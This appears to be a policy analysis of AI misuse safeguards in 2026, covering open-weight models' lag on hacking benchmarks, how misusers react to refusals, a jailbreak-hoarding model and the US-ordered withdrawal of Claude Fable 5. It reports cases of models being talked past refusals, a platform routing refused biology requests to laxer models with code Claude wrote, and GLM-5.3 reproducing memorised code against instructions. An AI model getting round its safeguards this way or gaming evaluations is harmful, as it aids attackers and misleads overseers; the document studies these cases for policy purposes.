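In the summer of 2026, some of the most capable models were also among the hardest to jailbreak. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol got furthest on The Last Ones, ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's jailbreaks. This is close to the best case for safeguards in the last section's arithmetic, but it depends on more than one company. If OpenAI had dropped its safeguards that summer, attackers blocked by Anthropic would have had a substitute at least as good for attacking networks.

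### Could safeguards keep rivals behind?

One company's safeguards may also limit the hacking skills of other models trained on its models' answers, which could explain Kimi K3's weak hacking scores. Training a model on a stronger model's answers is called distillation, and Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about attacks, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of advanced attack techniques. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may therefore have learned general skills and programming from Claude, but not attack skills.

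If so, a company's safeguards also keep its rivals' models weaker at attacks, so they help somewhat even against attackers who never try the guarded model. In the formula, they lower *r*. But this is conjecture based on an accusation. Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking, and a developer that wants the missing skills can train them another way. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai launched a month after Kimi K3, showed that a Chinese open-weight model could be much better at building exploits.

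### GLM-5.3 and the disagreement about the lag

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had solved none of the 100.

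GLM-5.3 was further behind in Irregular's tests. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after being told not to. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, makes clear that this happened in evaluations separate from the attacks, so it doesn't invalidate the three successful attacks. It is a reason to be suspicious of high scores on public benchmarks, whose solutions a model may have seen in training.

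Estimates of how far GLM-5.3 trails differ by two or three months. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, puts it about four months behind the leading American systems, The Straits Times reports. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for the research group Epoch AI, puts the gap at six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier measured general ability, and its *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models released since January 2026 trailed by an average of four months.

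| Source of the estimate | Open-weight model | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best models since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

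The tests disagree partly because they cover different skills. GLM-5.2 was closer to the leading models on short tasks than in a long attack, where one failure can end the attempt. The June version of Epoch AI's hacking index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. A model can nearly match Mythos Preview on one benchmark and still score well below it on average.

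The lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next one. AISI compares release dates, so it measures the lag at its shortest. Anyone who wanted an open-weight model with an ability slightly beyond that of Opus 4.6 had to wait for one released after GLM-5.2.

Closed models advance unevenly as well. Epoch AI placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. After such a jump, open-weight developers could improve at their usual pace and still fall further behind. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight developers would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one benchmark within weeks.

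Comparisons between models are safer within a single evaluation than across evaluations. In the joint evaluation, the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of exploit for about half the flaws in ExploitBench, but in Anthropic's run, Mythos Preview achieved a complete exploit in only 14% of attempts. The joint evaluation probably included newer models, and the two teams may have counted attempts differently.

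The hacking estimates don't show how far open-weight models trail in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. The closest available estimate is Epoch AI's four-month lag in general ability. For biology, that could be too short if developers leave dangerous material out of the training data, or too long if an attacker mostly lacks textbook knowledge, which many models already have. There is therefore better evidence about biology safeguards, on which all four hosted models did comparatively well, than about what a determined person could get from a downloaded model.

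### What does a lag of a few months buy?

The ExploitBench results show how quickly a safeguard's value can fall, assuming that attackers could build none of these exploits without AI and that success on the benchmark is a fair measure of uplift. In July 2026 the best open-weight model had produced none of the most serious exploits, so *r* was zero and a perfect safeguard on a leading model would have prevented all the harm that the model added. By the end of August attackers could download GLM-5.3, which succeeded 50 times for every 56 successes by Mythos Preview, so *r* was about 0.89. If every blocked attacker switched, a perfect safeguard on Mythos Preview would now prevent only 11% of the added harm.

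Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5 by then, so a safeguard on its newest model was still worth more than that. But the protection against older kinds of attack is permanently lost.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. She argues that the first company to reach an ability spends a great deal on it, but the cost then keeps falling until almost anyone can reproduce it. Stopping that spread permanently would take more and more intrusive controls. She would rather governments and companies treat the first appearance of an ability as a warning and use the following months to prepare for everyone having it. AISI holds a similar view, that safeguards give people time to prepare.

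Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by releasing Mythos Preview only to organisations that look after important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. The head start lasted from April until GLM-5.3 came out in August. It also depended on OpenAI's protection against jailbreaks, because GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in hacking ability in April. If GPT-5.5 had been as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.5, criminals might have used it instead of waiting to download GLM-5.3.

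However, the ten thousand vulnerabilities found are repaired only once the software's maker writes a fix and users install it. The fix can also help attackers, because a skilled reader can work out from the changed code what was wrong with the old version. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested this with Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. Its maker, Mozilla, publishes some security fixes before it ships them in an update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to write exploits that could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords as soon as the victim opened a web page. It did so for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 per release.

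A head start therefore helps most when software makers deliver fixes as soon as possible after publishing them. Otherwise, a rush of newly found vulnerabilities also leads to many published fixes that attackers can study before users receive them. Firefox updates itself on most computers, but many organisations run old systems that they can't replace or switch off at short notice. For them, a four-month head start may end before anything has changed.

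The main objection to relying on a lag is that it protects only the people who use it, and attackers tend to adapt faster. Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, is more optimistic about open-weight models because defenders can use them too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help fend off an intrusion by OpenAI's models. Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. Hugging Face is full of AI engineers, so it's a poor guide to what a hospital could do with the same model.

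For many crimes, the lag may hardly matter. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one difficult task. In his view, a model that can manage routine break-ins from start to finish, on the criminal's own machines where nobody watches, could change that economy more than a model that is excellent at building exploits but does nothing else. The important date would then be the release of GLM-5.2 in June, when it was still months behind. Saxe's argument is about what such a model could do, so we would need records of actual attacks to know whether he is right. But it is consistent with the arithmetic, because *r* is close to 1 for any job that an older model can do well enough, however far ahead the newest closed models are.

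Biological attacks are harder to prepare for in a few months. A company can't make people immune by sending out an update, and developing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment usually takes longer than any lag in the table. A four-month lag would still help a laboratory that already has a promising vaccine or a government with plans ready to carry out, but it would do little for a country that started planning only when the dangerous model appeared.

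## What do misusers do when one company stops them?

In records of real misuse, people who meet a refusal tend to reword the request or open another account, and some turn out to have been using several companies' models all along. The records rarely show someone switching to a rival's model after a refusal and finishing the same task there. Hardly anyone in the records gives up, but people who give up leave little evidence for a company to find.

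Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse they have found and stopped. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and describes the company's most notable cases, which Anthropic says are not typical.

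### Trying the same company again

A user loses little when a model refuses, so the obvious response is to ask the same model in another way. A user whom Anthropic linked to a Chinese police academy asked Claude for a report on suppressing unrest. Claude refused, but after the user made further attempts, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for police control. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian spyware developer, but it was less consistent once the developer broke the work into innocent-looking parts. OpenAI saw similar behavior from Russian-speaking criminals, who got harmless-looking pieces of code from ChatGPT and probably assembled them elsewhere.

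None of these people had to switch, because they could still get much of what they wanted from the guarded model. But they sometimes got less on the second attempt. A Russian operative who ran a propaganda campaign in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he used claims from anonymous sources instead. The campaign continued, but the refusal may have protected the people he wanted to name.

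Bans don't keep determined people away for long either. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Stop News, a Russian influence operation, returned to ChatGPT with new accounts after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a China-linked hacking group that had tried to use software that opens premium AI accounts automatically. Another group pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so a ban on one account would leave the others working.

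Keeping a supply of fresh accounts takes money and organisation, which a state-linked group has and a curious teenager usually doesn't. Bans are therefore least effective against the people in these reports.

### Sending refused requests to a rival

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request came from a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform's developer knew these customers disliked Claude's refusals, and had built a fallback that sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

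Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network behind them, and told the other AI companies affected. The operator was back within days. The developer then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if the platform still sent Claude a request it would refuse. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had presented the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals.

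Of the cases in the records, this one best fits the assumption that every blocked user switches. The scientists didn't need to know which model had the weakest safeguards or open an account with another company, because the developer had done that work once for all of them. That undermines two of the three conditions that would make a safeguard worth keeping, which are that blocked users don't know about the alternative and that they have difficulty reaching it. The third is that the alternative gives worse answers, but Anthropic doesn't report how good the competitor's answers were. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm. The chikungunya research went ahead, and Claude helped edit some of its written results.

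The safeguards worked better in a second biology case. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says this is because the filters on its stronger models block this kind of work. It judges that the researcher got mostly clerical help, far less than a stronger model could have given.

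In terms of the earlier formula, this user switched, but *r* was low. The substitute came from the same company, which still sold older models with lighter safeguards. Anthropic is judging how well its own filters worked, and it could not have seen whether the researcher also asked a capable model from another company the harder questions.

### Using several models from the start

Many misusers have accounts with several companies before anyone blocks them. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, which OpenAI then linked to an actor it had banned the year before under the name A2Z. OpenAI calls this a striking example of how such people move between models, but the link doesn't show whether the actor turned to Claude because of the ban or had already been using both models.

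The same doubt applies to a case in Kenya. OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to its service, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts with Claude. The posts never spread beyond a network of fake accounts and local influencers.

Some people combine models simply because each does a different job well. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps where most of the apparent singles were AI personas. Claude wrote the personas' messages, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the real people the studio paid to take part, and an image model produced pictures. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude rarely refused because each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so safeguards had little to do with the choice of models.

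So not every misuser who uses several models switched to them after a refusal. But people who already use several models can switch more easily after a refusal than a newcomer can. For them, the 20-hour delay in the earlier arithmetic might fall to a few minutes.

### Going ahead without the model

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who is now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). The operators had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

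OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag and cartoons on several websites. OpenAI's models don't appear to have made the cartoons, but one account had labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so the operators probably used another image tool. The user also wrote in status reports that the wider effort, which had hundreds of staff, ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers.

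The campaign reached almost nobody. By late November, its most popular YouTube video had four views, and its most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108. The refusal may have contributed by making the plan worse, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

AI-written text also seems to add little to such campaigns. OpenAI describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once. One, posted from an account with over 600,000 followers, drew more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, drew 57. If a model barely increases the harm, a safeguard on it can't prevent much, whether or not the operators switch to another model.

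A ban may come too late to stop someone who uses a model to build software. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic could end the consultant's access to Claude but couldn't switch the system off. By the time Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was developing guided weapons, the group had already built simulation software that worked without Claude. In both cases, refusing the early requests would have helped more than banning the users afterwards.

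### Which models do criminals choose?

Criminals mostly want the same models as everyone else. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group still found both state-backed and criminal hackers using ordinary commercial models. Some go to great lengths to get the best ones. A Russian-speaking extortionist attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Every attempt failed, but the extortionist evidently didn't consider all models interchangeable.

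Services made for criminals often depend on mainstream models too. By November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group had found several underground products that offered help with phishing, malware and finding software flaws. Security Affairs' *Google* reports that one service, Xanthorox, which was advertised as a private AI built for crime, was actually a combination of commercial and open-source tools. Most criminals can't build their own model, so a mainstream company's safeguards can hinder a criminal service's customers, at least until the seller switches to another model.

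Many criminals don't pay for AI, so price matters less than one might expect. They steal API keys, the codes that let software use a paid account. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks. This is called LLMjacking, and Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) says the aim is to use expensive AI services for free. Other criminals resell the stolen access, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

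Someone using a stolen API key doesn't pay for the model, so they have little reason to settle for a cheap one with weak safeguards. The key also hides the thief, because the activity appears under the victim's name. This weakens the usual assumption that criminals who fear being traced will prefer a downloaded model.

Some misusers do prefer open-weight models. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report on Google's findings from September 2026, describes a Chinese espionage group, UNC6508, that breaks into organisations' cloud accounts and installs open-weight models there. The victim pays for the computing, so the group doesn't have to buy hardware, and no AI company can monitor its requests.

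Most of these cases began before GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026. Saxe's prediction that criminals would adopt such models may still be right, and any such shift would take time to appear in the companies' records.

### Abusive images and the Grok scandal

Downloaded models have displaced hosted ones most clearly in the making of abusive images. Bengio and colleagues reported that open-weight generators are popular for making child sexual abuse images, but that popularity doesn't show how many offenders had first tried a hosted model and were refused.

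The case of Grok suggests that one more careless company can still add substantial harm, because not everyone who wants to make abusive images has already moved to such tools. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot built into it, to undress people in photographs. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images and included pictures of people in swimwear, so its estimate is not a count of illegal images.

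Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations. X first allowed only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, and later said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

Free software had been able to make such images for years, so we would expect a small effect if people just went elsewhere. But Grok required no installation or skill, and it posted the results in public, where victims and their friends could see them. Many users probably acted on impulse or copied others. In the formula, *r* was close to 1 for the images themselves, but *s* must have been low for these users, who would never have set up an image generator at home.

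Some users had surely made similar images with other tools before, so not all of the three million were additional. To measure switching, we would need to know how many images people made with other tools before and after X restricted Grok. The scandal is still good evidence that a company with a huge audience can cause a great deal of harm by dropping a safeguard, even when equally capable tools are free. It is weaker evidence about terrorists or professional hackers, who are willing to take more trouble.

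### What the records leave out

Companies can describe only the misusers they catch. For example, Anthropic based a study of hacking on 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. That set excludes people whom its filters and investigators missed, and people who left after one refusal. Nobody can calculate *s* from such data, because a company doesn't know how many people left or where they went.

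OpenAI could tell that Stop News had used other companies' tools to make videos, but not which ones. A Chinese operation in Syria, trying to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters, asked Claude for help with covert interrogation. Claude declined, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the operators managed without the help or got it from another model. Occasionally a user comes back and reveals what they did after being refused, as the user behind the Takaichi campaign did, but a careful user wouldn't reveal this.

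The evidence gap is largest for downloaded models, because no company receives the requests. If thousands of criminals had moved to open-weight models during 2026, the threat reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might look much the same as they do now. Investigators would have to find the evidence on seized computers or in the traces left by an attack.

A lack of reported misuse is also hard to interpret. Apart from one case of distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period its report covers. Misusers may have switched to weaker models because of Fable's and Mythos's stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 had been on sale only since June, Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

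Another possible reason for the quiet is that the best attackers are waiting. The blog post *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that using a jailbreak makes the developer more likely to discover and fix it, so someone who finds a good one may save it for a more capable model. The post compares this to hoarding secret software flaws, and cites an estimate that the typical flaw stays secret for about five years.

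The post includes a simple model of the choice. Suppose a jailbreak has an even chance of still working after *h* months, and that models double in capability every *τ* months, with each doubling adding one more unit of value to the jailbreak. The expected value of waiting Δ months, compared with using the jailbreak at once, is then

*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*)

The first part falls as the jailbreak becomes less likely to work, and the second rises as models improve. The best time to wait is *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months, where *h* is the jailbreak's half-life in months, or zero if that is negative. The post sets *τ* at 4.3 months, based on an estimate by the research group METR of how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles. Waiting then increases the value only if the half-life is longer than about three months. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is a little over four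 months and increases the value by about 20%. With a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months and nearly doubles the value.

So whether attackers should wait depends on how long a jailbreak lasts, which the post doesn't measure. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably don't last as long as most software flaws, because the developer can fix the model for everyone at once. The calculation also assumes that an attacker uses a jailbreak only once, but a careful attacker might use it sparingly now and still have it later. A criminal who needs money this month has little reason to wait for a gain of 20%. The users in Anthropic's report who got past refusals mostly reworded or divided their requests, and those techniques are hardly worth saving for a better model.

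The argument is more convincing for a state that can wait. Such an attacker would leave the guarded model alone until a version worth attacking came out, rather than switch to another model. Companies would see few serious attacks on their best models and might conclude that their safeguards had driven attackers elsewhere, when attackers had yet to use their strongest jailbreaks.

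## What did the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw its two newest models over a jailbreak, while rivals' models stayed on sale. Attackers could use several other models to get the help that this jailbreak unlocked, so the withdrawal probably prevented very little harm. The best argument for the withdrawal is that it removed the most capable model in case someone found a much worse jailbreak, but there is no public sign that anyone had.

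### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. When Fable 5's filters caught a risky request about hacking, biology or chemistry, they sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government helped test Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release.

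That week, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials and then to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The government acted only against Anthropic, although *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

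Over three calls on Friday, senior officials urged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He replied that the jailbreak was narrow. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, report that this didn't persuade the officials, who had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls, which required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

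The two sides describe that Friday differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, says that Amodei refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to act and no earlier warning of a national security threat. Officials say they spent hours asking for cooperation. Both accounts of the timing could be true, because about four hours passed between the first call and the letter, and the deadline may have come late in the afternoon. Even four hours is very little time to repair a filter and test the repair.

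Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost daily. On June 26 the Commerce Department let selected trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Amazon's researchers tested the models on open-source code with known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got the information with a different, ordinary-looking request. Turning the output into test scripts then took several manual steps. This description comes from Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the firm's founder, Katie Moussouris, who believes she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper. She argues that the researchers had asked for routine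 defensive work, and that Anthropic couldn't block such work without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the results as a small number of minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's later post added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. But Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

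Anthropic had an interest in that result and gave Moussouris the paper. But anyone with the paper and a few accounts could check the claim, so inventing it would have been risky. The officials who cited the NSA's check gave no details of its findings.

The administration's argument was mainly about the model's abilities, and only partly about what Amazon's researchers had got out of it. Nolan reports that one official said rivals' models didn't pose the same national security risk because they had not exceeded Mythos's level of ability. On this view, only Fable 5's safeguards protected the public from an unusually dangerous model, so any hole in them mattered. This worry is reasonable, but the jailbreak added little to it. Anthropic had said at launch that narrow jailbreaks were to be expected, and testers had failed to find a universal one in thousands of hours of searching. FAR.AI didn't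 find one in July either, although Anthropic had improved the filters by then.

The order may have had reasons besides the jailbreak. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Herrera and Nolan describe a report that the NSA had been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, partly because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House never raised this in talks about the jailbreak.

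Concern about foreign access would explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards did not affect Mythos 5, whose users already had a less restricted model. Some critics instead suspected a political motive, because Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models. Sacks denies that the dispute and the order were connected.

### GLM-5.2 arrives

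Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used one of the weaker Claude models still on sale to take over a computer with ransomware. In a letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House of Representatives asked the Commerce Department whether the dangerous ability was unique to one model and whether the department had judged every model, including open-weight ones, by the same standard. They also asked for the results of those tests.

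Critics soon had a more striking example in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, describes it as a free Chinese model that finds software flaws about as well as one of America's most restricted systems. Sivesind dates its release to June 13, the day after the order, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives June 16. If that comparison is right, the government had taken a guarded model off the market just as an unguarded equivalent became available to anyone with the hardware to run it.

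The tests behind this comparison were narrower than the headlines suggested. The security company Semgrep tested for one type of flaw, which lets a user open someone else's records. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that combines how many real flaws a system finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own software, built for this task, scored between 53% and 61%. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 is good at helping people find flaws, but that no test shows it matching Mythos at building attacks.

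CAISI's results support that distinction. It tested the models on ExploitBench and a set of difficult hacking puzzles, again with the American models' outer safeguards turned off.

| Model | Building exploits | Hacking puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GLM-5.2 was far behind Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, at building exploits, but it refused such work less often. It never refused on ten exploit-building tasks, although it refused most openly malicious requests.

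Amazon's researchers had mostly got help with finding flaws, which is what GLM-5.2 did best. Defenders of the order could fairly say that GLM-5.2 was no replacement for an unguarded Mythos, but the researchers hadn't unlocked one. In the table, GPT-5.5 also did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles, which casts some doubt on the official's claim that no rival had reached Mythos's level.

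Officials couldn't have taken GLM-5.2 into account when they wrote the letter, but they kept the controls in place for two weeks after the model came out.

### What did the withdrawal prevent, and what did it cost?

If Anthropic's tests are right, *r* was close to 1 for the help that the jailbreak unlocked, because models still on sale could give the same help. In that case, withdrawing Fable 5 could have stopped only attackers who didn't know about those models or didn't bother to switch. Moussouris says the order did nothing to impede attackers, but she has no records of what they did that month.

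The calculation would change if someone had found a universal jailbreak that gave attackers everything the model could do. The exploit scores can serve as a very rough measure of how much each model helps an attacker. GLM-5.2's score is 37% of Mythos Preview's, so if every blocked attacker had switched to GLM-5.2, the withdrawal would have prevented about 63% of the added harm. If attackers could have jailbroken GPT-5.5 just as easily, it would have prevented about 29%. Both figures are probably too low for Mythos 5, which is stronger than Mythos Preview.

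That is a substantial benefit, but it depends on somebody finding such a jailbreak during those three weeks. The same model then returned with a better filter against one narrow technique. Unless the negotiations also produced unannounced protections, the risk of a universal jailbreak was about the same in July as on June 11.

Defenders were worse off immediately. Partners who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in important software lost access for two weeks, and those outside the first approved group waited longer. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss also hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order. Its organiser, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, told Axios that the order set a precedent against American models doing defensive research.

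Defenders could switch models too, so they lost only the advantage Mythos 5 had over the next best model they could use. But the vetted partners had been using the model's full hacking skills, which attackers could reach only by getting past Fable 5's safeguards. For the most advanced work, defenders therefore lost more from the order than attackers did.

The loss of Fable 5 probably mattered less for security than the loss of Mythos 5. Its filters were already sending many security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed on sale. The withdrawal did more harm to people who used Fable 5 for other things. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using it when it disappeared.

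Anthropic keeps Fable 5's conversations for 30 days, so it could have checked whether anyone besides Amazon used the technique between June 9 and June 12, and for what. If a China-linked group had used it, the case for the order would be much stronger. Anthropic's later threat report contained almost no cases of misuse of these models, which is weak evidence that there was little to prevent.

Other companies could look for a rise in hacking requests from new accounts after June 12, which would show that attackers had moved to their models. To measure how much the suspension hurt defensive work, Anthropic's partners could count how many serious flaws they found and fixed each week before, during and after it. CAISI could repeat Amazon's test on every leading model, with normal safeguards on, and publish the results. Counts of successful attacks would be much less useful, because they vary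 too much from week to week to reveal the effect of a three-week suspension.

### What changed afterwards?

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that the new filter passes routine debugging to a weaker model, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Her complaint is less serious if, as she argues, other models find the same bugs, because a programmer whom Fable 5 blocks can use one of them.

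The company also set up a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks, and promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. In July Anthropic explained that it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding security flaws that other widely available models can't find, but would like to allow the rest, because defenders need to find flaws too. Its draft scale for jailbreak severity uses the same comparison. Even an embarrassing jailbreak gets the lowest rating if it gives an attacker nothing beyond his existing tools.

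By that standard, Amazon's discovery would probably have rated at or near the bottom. Anthropic wrote the scale after the dispute, so it is hardly a neutral judge. Because the scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, a jailbreak's rating can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a famous software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone discover it before anyone else knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A safeguard designed this way can therefore get weaker as rivals improve, even if the model behind it stays the same.

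To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on rules for future releases. It also offered officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that the exact terms remain secret, so outsiders can't easily tell what would count as a breach.

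An executive order from June 2 had already created a voluntary system that lets developers show the government a model up to 30 days before release. The system looked less voluntary after the Fable 5 case, when Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use it (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own risk assessment, and confirmed that it had not gone through a review by other departments.

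It is less certain whether the government could do this again. Export rules cover releasing a technology to a foreigner, but someone who uses a hosted model receives only its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. A company challenged the order in court on June 23.

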